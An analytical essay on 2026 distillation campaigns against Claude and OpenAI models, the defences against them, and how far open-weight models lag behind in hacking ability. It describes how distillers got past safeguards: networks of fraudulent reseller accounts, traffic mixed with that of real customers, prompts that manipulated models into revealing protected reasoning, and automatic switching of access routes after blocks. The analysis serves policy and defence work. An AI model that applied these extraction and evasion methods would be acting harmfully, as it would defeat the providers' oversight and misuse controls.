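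The student is unlikely to inherit the teacher's safeguards, since a collection of code and mathematics contains few refusals to imitate. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring work outside the teacher, so training on its answers cannot reproduce them. The distiller can add safeguards, but Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that companies have released distilled models without safeguards that match their abilities. Its example is Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, which it accuses of distilling the hacking skills of leading US models.

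Safeguards on the teacher model restrict what a distiller can collect. When Claude Fable 5 passes a hacking question to Opus 4.8, the distiller gets only the weaker model's answer. But Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's security skills to its general ability in programming and reasoning, and a distiller can collect examples of both with harmless requests.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

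On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial versions of politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
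| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding and work with tools |

DeepSeek's campaign had by far the fewest exchanges, but that count is a crude measure of a campaign's value. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which provides the reward signal that reinforcement learning needs. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign.

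Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Interconnects estimates that the campaigns totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly from MiniMax. For comparison, one fine-tuning dataset for the open model Olmo 3 had 20 billion. The campaigns could therefore have supplied a very large amount of training data, even if the distillers threw most of it away.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that ran networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

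Each account averaged about 690 exchanges, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach within a few weeks. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for similarities between accounts, such as nearly identical prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A request for careful data analysis looks suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and the Moonshot requests contained details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. The company also used the disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. That is a reason for some caution about its claims of how much the companies gained.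 There is less reason to doubt that the campaigns happened, because other companies had also observed them on their platforms.

### How MiniMax switched within 24 hours

Anthropic attributed the campaign to MiniMax using details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Because the campaign was still running, Anthropic could follow it from data collection to the launch of MiniMax's model. It saw nearly half of the campaign's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that Claude model's release.

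MiniMax could move this quickly because it already had accounts, resellers who could replace them, and prompts that had worked on older Claude models. API customers normally name the model in each request, so the switch itself may have taken minutes. A company starting from nothing would have to arrange access first, but several companies now have such operations running, so extraction is likely to begin on the first day of public access.

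The episode provides little evidence about what MiniMax gained from the new model. Anthropic did not name the model, say how many of the 13 million exchanges came from it, or say how much those exchanges improved MiniMax's own model. More than half of the traffic stayed on older models, perhaps because they were cheaper or because MiniMax wanted to finish datasets it had already begun. A distiller that is close to launching a student model may also not want to repeat part of the training for a slightly better teacher.

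Later campaigns were much larger. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, reports that Anthropic counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them, made between May and July, to Alibaba. If Alibaba's campaign lasted all three months, it averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day. At that rate, a distiller could match MiniMax's total in about eight days. Preparing the data, training and testing would then take up most of the time needed to produce a usable copy.

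ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) says that Alibaba's campaign targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although Anthropic released the stronger Fable 5 in June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes only one misuse case that involved Fable- or Mythos-class models, and it was a distillation case.

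Some distillers also obtained data without inventing requests. ClawBeat reports that they silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude and bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. This makes detection harder, because the requests come from real users and lack the repetitive pattern that exposed the earlier campaigns.

### OpenAI's account of July 2026

On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign against its own models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators were after *protected reasoning*, the model's internal record of how it worked through a task. They manipulated the models into reproducing it in a form they could read, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database.

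Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives the dates:

- On 1 July, OpenAI saw the first low-level activity.
- On 24 and 25 July, it observed 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users.
- By 28 July, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation that day.

The 4,000 users sent an average of four suspicious prompts each over the two days. A per-account usage limit low enough to stop them would also have stopped almost everyone else. OpenAI instead had to recognise the same method across thousands of accounts, which is easier once the campaign has grown.

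The activity lasted 27 days from the first sign until OpenAI disrupted it. Most of the growth seems to have come at the end, so OpenAI may have stopped the campaign before it collected much. If the exchanges were as long as Interconnects assumes, 16,000 of them would contain 160 to 400 million tokens, at most 2% of the Olmo 3 dataset. But those exchanges cover only two days, and hidden reasoning is probably worth more per token than ordinary answers.

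OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, though it was unsure whether all the activity was related. Johnson found no technical evidence in OpenAI's post for this attribution, and the company declined to elaborate, citing security. Moonshot may well have been involved, since Anthropic had accused it of similar behaviour, but readers have to take OpenAI's word for it. Who was responsible matters for sanctions or a lawsuit, but makes little difference to how quickly the campaign grew.

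OpenAI banned accounts, tightened its sign-up process, monitored its network more closely and fixed the bug the operators had used. It said other companies' models had the same weakness, and it shared what it knew through the Frontier Model Forum.

### What the defences achieved

By autumn, both companies had figures on how well their defences worked. Anthropic reported on 12 October that, according to early evidence, its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, specifies that the reduction was in the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted.

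许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* describes three layers of defence. Anthropic limits how API customers can reuse the model's hidden reasoning, runs classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and makes repeated attempts more expensive by tightening usage limits and charging for blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

OpenAI measured the share of test attacks that succeeded. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. An automatically generated summary, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), adds that the rate for reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

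In OpenAI's test, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but a campaign can make many attempts. At those rates, 13 million attempts would yield about 7 million pieces of reasoning from GPT-6 Astra and 26,000 from GPT-6.2 Astra. The 26,000 might still be useful, but the distiller would probably lose its accounts long before collecting them all, because almost every attempt would fail and OpenAI could notice the failures.

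Both companies tested their own defences, and their figures are limited in different ways. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so if a distiller evaded its monitoring, the reduction would look larger than it was. OpenAI's test can include only attacks that its staff or their models devised. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6 Astra to September, well after OpenAI disrupted the July campaign. More than half of the test attacks still worked on that model, which suggests that blocking one method left others open.

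According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the US agencies found that distillers switched automatically to another access route after a block and checked whether a provider had altered its model's behaviour to spoil the data. Independent testers free to invent new attacks, like those who test safeguards against jailbreaks, would provide better evidence than either company's figures.

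### How much does the hidden reasoning matter?

Even if the hidden reasoning were perfectly protected, distillers could still train on the answers and summaries that every customer receives. 许 reports that Anthropic compared two student models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems. The one trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Protecting the reasoning made the copy noticeably worse, but it still solved most of the problems.

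Javaheri and colleagues think comparisons like this may exaggerate the protection. They point out that earlier tests of defences, including Anthropic's, measured the student immediately after distillation, whereas a real distiller would continue with reinforcement learning. In their experiments, a small open model reconstructed approximate reasoning from summaries and final answers. After reinforcement learning, students trained on these reconstructions performed about as well as students trained on the original reasoning. The method also worked with data from closed models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

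They found the same problem with a defence that slightly distorts the teacher's outputs to make them bad training data. The distortion made students worse at first, but reinforcement learning almost erased the difference at the two lower strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10% and 30%. The effect lasted only at a strength that cut the teacher's performance by 86%, and nobody would pay for such a model. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

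OpenAI, by contrast, found that students trained on exact reasoning still did better than those trained on summaries after some reinforcement learning, O’Shei reports. Its students were trained on coding and defensive security work. Both findings may be right. Javaheri and colleagues studied mathematics with students of at most 3 billion parameters, while OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning. A large company that trains for longer might close the gap OpenAI saw, or longer tasks such as finding software flaws might depend more on the exact steps. Nobody has published a test at the scale of a real campaign.

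The answer determines how long the defences delay a rival. In the earlier example with the software maintainers, the rival took 45 days to collect outputs. If it needed the hidden reasoning and could not increase its attempts, a 90% cut would extend the collection to 450 days. Other developers would almost certainly have built an equally good model by then. If summaries were nearly as good, the collection would still take 45 days, and the rival would only need some extra computing to reconstruct the reasoning.

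A distiller can also move to a less protected model, as Anthropic acknowledges. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), which was published before these defences appeared, is pessimistic about stopping distillation. The defences make that conclusion look a little too strong for the best-protected models, but a distiller can still improve a weak student model with a lesser teacher.

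### The price for honest customers

Customers also have legitimate uses for the reasoning that developers hide. O’Shei argues that they pay for it and need it to supervise *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and without it a customer may notice only after the agent has deleted something important. Customers lost much of this access earlier, when developers began to show summaries instead of full reasoning, but the new defences make it less likely that customers will get the full version back.

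Anthropic's restrictions also break some software. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error if a customer changes earlier parts of a conversation but keeps the model's reasoning about them. Many legitimate programs do this, for example to shorten a long conversation. Their developers can use Anthropic's new tools or let the API discard the reasoning, which can significantly increase the number of tokens they pay for.

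To limit disruption, Anthropic first applied the rule only to accounts created on or after 31 August, because it saw the most distillation among new accounts. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand, according to 许. A customer that sends 100,000 requests a day could still have up to 100 of them blocked, and since 24 September it would have to pay for those too. This seems tolerable if the defence works, though the affected customers get no direct benefit.

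Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by refusing distillers, which makes its effort more credible. The lost revenue also means that a developer in financial difficulty would be tempted to keep serving distillers, since they are large, paying customers.

### Would a small first stage help?

A distiller would find it much harder to hide among 200 known organisations than among millions of customers. Making 13 million exchanges through Project Glasswing would have required an average of 65,000 from each member. The distiller could not have opened thousands of new accounts and sent four prompts from each. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and Mythos Preview's output price of $125 per million, the traffic would have added roughly $16 million to $41 million to the members' bills, which somebody would presumably have questioned.

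Heavy traffic is not always suspicious in such a programme, because a company that scans all its code generates many automated requests. But the developer can call a member and ask what it is doing, which is impossible with 15,000 unknown users. It can also compare all the accounts more easily. Javaheri and colleagues suggest defences that examine requests in batches instead of one at a time, which should work better when there are fewer accounts to hide a batch in.

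A small release stage would not stop someone from taking a small amount of data. A distiller with the kind of access the Discord group had to Mythos Preview might collect a few thousand valuable examples, but a campaign as large as MiniMax's would be hard to hide for long.

Most of this advantage disappears once the model opens to the public. Distillers can use the accounts they already have for older models, and 24 hours later the developer may face the same campaign it would have faced without the first stage. As with jailbreaks, seeing no distillation during the first stage is poor evidence that the developer's defences work, because distillers without access generate no traffic to study.

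Delaying extraction can still help, as it did for the faster defenders in the maintainers example. The real gain may be somewhat smaller than the 30 days in that example, because the rival can use that time to improve its student model with data from older models and may then need less data from the new one.

A developer could keep part of the advantage by making the public release gradual too. Customers with a verified identity and a long, ordinary history could get the model first, and new accounts weeks later. Anthropic's phased rule for new accounts already uses similar information, though it restricts what customers can do with the reasoning, not which model they can use. Distillers would respond by stealing or buying older accounts, which are scarcer and more expensive than new ones. The delay would last only as long as the developer was willing to turn away new customers, including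 honest ones.

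## Kimi K3 and the time rivals need to catch up

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI, one of the companies Anthropic had accused of distilling Claude, launched Kimi K3. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a program that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The public had had access to Fable for less than three weeks in total. A White House official soon alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable. If that was how Moonshot built K3, a rival can use access to a new model to build a strong competitor within weeks.

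### Could Moonshot have used Fable?

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable to the public |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches it off after the US government's order |
| 1 July | Fable returns |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 as a hosted model |
| 22 July | The White House official accuses Moonshot |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |

The last date comes from LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a launch-day announcement of software for running the model.

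Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained Fable's outputs, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the dates made distillation possible.

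Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusation political and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued in the same statement that distillation was widespread in both countries.

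Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and nobody could collect the data and train such a model from scratch in 15 days, so Moonshot must have started long before Fable was public. But a developer can add another model's answers late in training, during fine-tuning.

Xian also left out the three days in June. At the average rate of Alibaba's campaign against Claude, about 1.6 million exchanges a day, three days would yield roughly 50 to 120 billion tokens, at least twice the size of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning dataset. Moonshot would then have had almost five weeks to train on them. The dates therefore rule out Fable as the basis of K3, but Moonshot could still have used Fable's outputs late in training.

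K3's test results do not settle the matter either. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics could point to distillation. Fable's safeguards would have kept most of its hacking skill from a distiller, but a company that concentrated on coding would get the same pattern. Some models also call themselves Claude, which suggests that they learned from Claude's answers during fine-tuning, but this does not show which version they used or how much it helped.

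Kratsios's claim is possible but unproven. Only Anthropic's account records or Moonshot's training data could show what happened, and neither company has published them.

### How much does distillation explain?

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, thinks distillation contributed relatively little to K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* points to the model's new architecture and training methods, which Moonshot says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. Moonshot could not have achieved that gain by asking Claude questions. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the evaluation company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

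Lambert had already argued in February that using another model's outputs is "fundamentally a research problem". The strongest model is often not the best teacher. In *Open models recap*, a July podcast with Brand, Lambert says that the best open dataset for teaching reasoning came from QwQ-32B, by then a very old model. He adds that many researchers had tried to do better with answers from newer models such as GLM-5.2, and that nobody knew why they had failed.

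Lambert's other argument is about reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a model's skill. The student has to learn from its own attempts, so the teacher's answers cannot replace them. The teacher could grade the attempts, but Lambert thinks this would be far too expensive with a model like Fable, because a large training run may involve 20 to 40 million attempts.

The expense of grading with Fable may be less of an obstacle than Lambert suggests. Suppose Fable reads 30 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each and writes a 1,000-token verdict on every one. Fortune (2026) gives Fable's price as $50 per million tokens of output. If input costs a fifth as much as output, as it did for Mythos Preview, the grading costs about $16.5 million, less than 1% of the $2 billion Moonshot raised in May. However, grading everything in 15 days would have taken 2 million requests a day, more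 than Alibaba's campaign averaged, and Anthropic would have had a good chance of noticing. Lambert also doubts that Fable would grade better than a smaller model built for the purpose.

In a June report, also titled *Adversarial Distillation*, the Washington think tank CNAS argues that the gains from distillation are large. The gains build on each other, because a student model trained on a better model's examples can learn from harder problems when it starts reinforcement learning, and the developer can then use the improved model to make better data for the next one. CNAS adds that capable companies in a competitive market would be unlikely to keep distilling if it did not help. It also cites a Fudan University researcher who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts".

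The companies' behaviour shows that distillation is worth its price, but the price may be low. Lambert describes distillation as a way to get more computing power without owning the chips, which would make it attractive even if it only saved some work. CNAS also overstates the amount of data. It says that the tokens taken from Claude, even divided among the three companies Anthropic named in February, exceed the fine-tuning dataset of DeepSeek's R1 model by orders of magnitude. That dataset had an estimated 6.4 billion tokens, and a third of the Claude tokens would be about 8 to 21 times that. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's campaign produced only 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset.

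To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to train the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also acknowledges that comparing American and Chinese models is no substitute, because a company's choice of what to work on can produce the same strengths and weaknesses as distillation.

People with inside knowledge disagree as well. In November, Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* cited an unnamed official who said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official may have seen intelligence that is not public, but the government was also defending a policy against distillation.

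Lambert's estimate that a distiller gains a few months in a particular skill seems the most plausible. A model that depended entirely on its teacher should rarely beat it, but some distilled models do beat theirs. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten hacking scenarios. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Z.ai had allegedly distilled. Ten scenarios are a small sample, but they were based on flaws that were not public, so Z.ai could not have trained its model on the answers.

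If distillation saves a rival three months, a perfect defence against it would lengthen a five-month lag to eight months. The extra time would help defenders substantially, but it would not keep the capability away from anyone for long.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Evaluators usually measure the lag by testing an open-weight model, finding the closed model that performed about as well, and subtracting the release dates. The UK's AISI did this in July with 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. It gave each model five attempts at each task and usually ten at each network. Taking over one network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

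CAISI, the US government's testing centre, instead combines many tests into one scale. On the scale in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solves a task half the time would therefore solve it about 91% of the time if it scored 400 points higher. Epoch AI also uses a combined index for hacking, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

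Two other evaluations cover the beginning and end of the period: Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring | DeepSeek V4 Pro | US frontier, about eight months earlier | General ability | 8 months |
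| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, among others | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier, 6 to 7 months earlier | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Hacking | About 5 months |

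Lambert estimated a lag of 3 to 5 months for K3's general ability. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* put it at four months or more, with six as the best guess. Florian Brand, who works on open models, complained in the podcast that each side of this debate picks the tests that suit it. The governments' figures avoid some of that problem because both institutes used the same tests on all the models they compared. They also switched off the outer safeguards on the closed US models, so refusals did not make those models look weaker than they are.

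The lag also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, and it withheld the weights of K3.1 Pro from October to November. Chinese developers are therefore staging their own releases, though briefly.

A lag of a few months can mean a big difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a closed model can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as those an open-weight model 4 months behind can handle, and 2.8 times as long if the lag is 7 months. Newer models have improved faster than that.

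### General scores and dangerous abilities

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview show that a model can be close to the frontier on popular tests and still be much worse at hacking, so a single average would be misleading.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
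| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real programming problems | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known browser flaw into an attack | 21.4 | 57.2 |

The difficulty of the tests explains part of the pattern. Both models answer nearly all the mathematics and science questions, so those tests cannot show which model is better. GLM-5.2 also falls far behind on PortBench, a hard test that CAISI keeps private, even though that test has nothing to do with hacking.

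ExploitBench is the closest test to what attackers do after a software maker publishes a patch. The model receives a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, so it could already attack a small, badly defended company if someone gave it access.

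K3 was therefore further behind in hacking than its coding scores suggested. GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern when measured in months, with a lag of 4 months in hacking and 6 months overall. A developer planning a staged release needs to know the lag for the specific ability it is worried about, because the overall lag can overstate or understate it.

The GLM models' safeguards also add little to the lag. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a criminal purpose.

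Ahmed (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that by September, Anthropic considered GLM-5.3 to have hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos, with weak safeguards. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate. GLM-5.3 appeared in August, so a lag of 6 to 7 months would put it level with the best closed models of January and February, which came before Mythos Preview. Anthropic benefits when people see its Chinese competitors as dangerous, but "Mythos-class" is also a loose category, and a model can match Mythos Preview on some hacking tasks and do worse on others.

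### Was Anthropic's forecast right?

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between 2 December 2026 and 2 June 2027. It also warned that these companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse, and that cyberattacks could then become much more frequent.

OpenAI already had such a model, GPT-5.5, when Anthropic made the prediction. Z.ai followed within four months of the prediction, if Anthropic's judgment of GLM-5.3 is correct, and Moonshot followed within six. On 8 December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, which have stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest of the three.

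At least three other companies had therefore reached or come close to this level at the start of the forecast period. Whether three is "many" is debatable, and the forecast has six months left. But the release of a downloadable model of this class, the event that matters most to defenders, came earlier than Anthropic's range implied.

The predicted increase in attacks is harder to check. In July, Lambert thought an open-weight Mythos would do relatively little harm. Lambert (2026) reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a run of critical software flaws called "Black October". These were mostly disclosures, which can surge because defenders are finding more flaws. Lambert reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were overstretched, but also saw the rush to patch as a sign that the system was working. None of this shows that attackers were using open-weight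 models.

### Falling costs

Not everyone can use a model as soon as its weights are published. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* says running K3 well takes racks of chips costing $4 million to $6 million each. Lambert expected it to be perhaps another month before other companies could adapt K3 and use it on a large scale. Most users will rent the model from a company that owns the hardware, and that company may keep records or refuse some customers.

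These obstacles shrink as costs fall. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, which means it halves roughly every three months. The decline is uneven. The cost of scoring 75% on a graduate-level science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, while the average rate would give a drop of less than 50-fold.

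AISI's July figures allow a rough check of whether Epoch AI's rate of cost decline holds for hacking. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. That 2.5-fold fall is close to the 2.4-fold fall implied by Epoch AI's rate. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on the tasks they shared, a far larger fall than the rate implies for a five-month gap.

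Lower costs let more people use a capability, and let each of them use it more often. If an attempt to break into a small network costs $85, about what AISI paid for one run with Opus 4.6, and succeeds one time in ten, a criminal with $1,000 could make 11 attempts and expect about one success. A year later, at Epoch AI's rate of decline, an attempt would cost $6.54, and the same $1,000 would pay for 152 attempts, with about 15 successes.

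Cheaper AI also means defenders pay less to search their own software. But it helps them least with their slowest steps, such as a volunteer maintainer testing a patch or a hospital installing one, because the time those steps take does not fall 13-fold a year.

### How long is the adaptation buffer?

If the adaptation buffer ends when an open-weight model of similar ability appears, it lasts about 4 to 7 months for hacking, based on the 2026 figures. In the two most direct cases, GLM-5.3's weights came out about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and K3.1 Pro's came out about five months after Mythos 5. Renting the model, adapting it and waiting for prices to fall can add some months for attackers with little money or skill.

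For comparison, the other intervals in these cases are much shorter.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new Claude model | MiniMax moves nearly half its traffic to it | Under 24 hours |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview | OpenAI releases the similarly skilled GPT-5.5, with safeguards | 16 days |
| First release of Fable 5 | Launch of Kimi K3, far weaker at hacking | 37 days |
| Release of Mythos 5 | Downloadable model with similar hacking skills | About 5 months |

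People gain access to a new model and begin extracting its capabilities within hours, but a working copy that anyone can download takes more than a hundred times as long to appear.

The buffer is much shorter for an attacker who can jailbreak a closed model. GPT-5.5 was public within weeks, and experts have jailbroken some closed models within hours. A defender who is likely to face skilled jailbreakers should therefore not count on a five-month buffer.

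Moonshot and Z.ai would have needed months to build their models even if Anthropic had given everyone Mythos Preview in April, so staged release did not create most of this time. Lambert calls the lag of open-weight models "our natural buffer". Withholding Mythos Preview from the public may have added some weeks by making distillation harder, but its larger effect was to give the Glasswing members a head start within the buffer.

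The buffer could also shrink. The lag AISI measures narrowed between 2025 and July 2026, although the institute found in December that it had changed little since. Lambert thinks Chinese developers get more out of each dollar than American ones, partly because catching up costs less than going first, and reports that they now have considerably more computing power than they had for their previous models. If the lag fell to two months, even an early-access stage that began on the day a capability was discovered would end before many organisations had installed their first round of patches.
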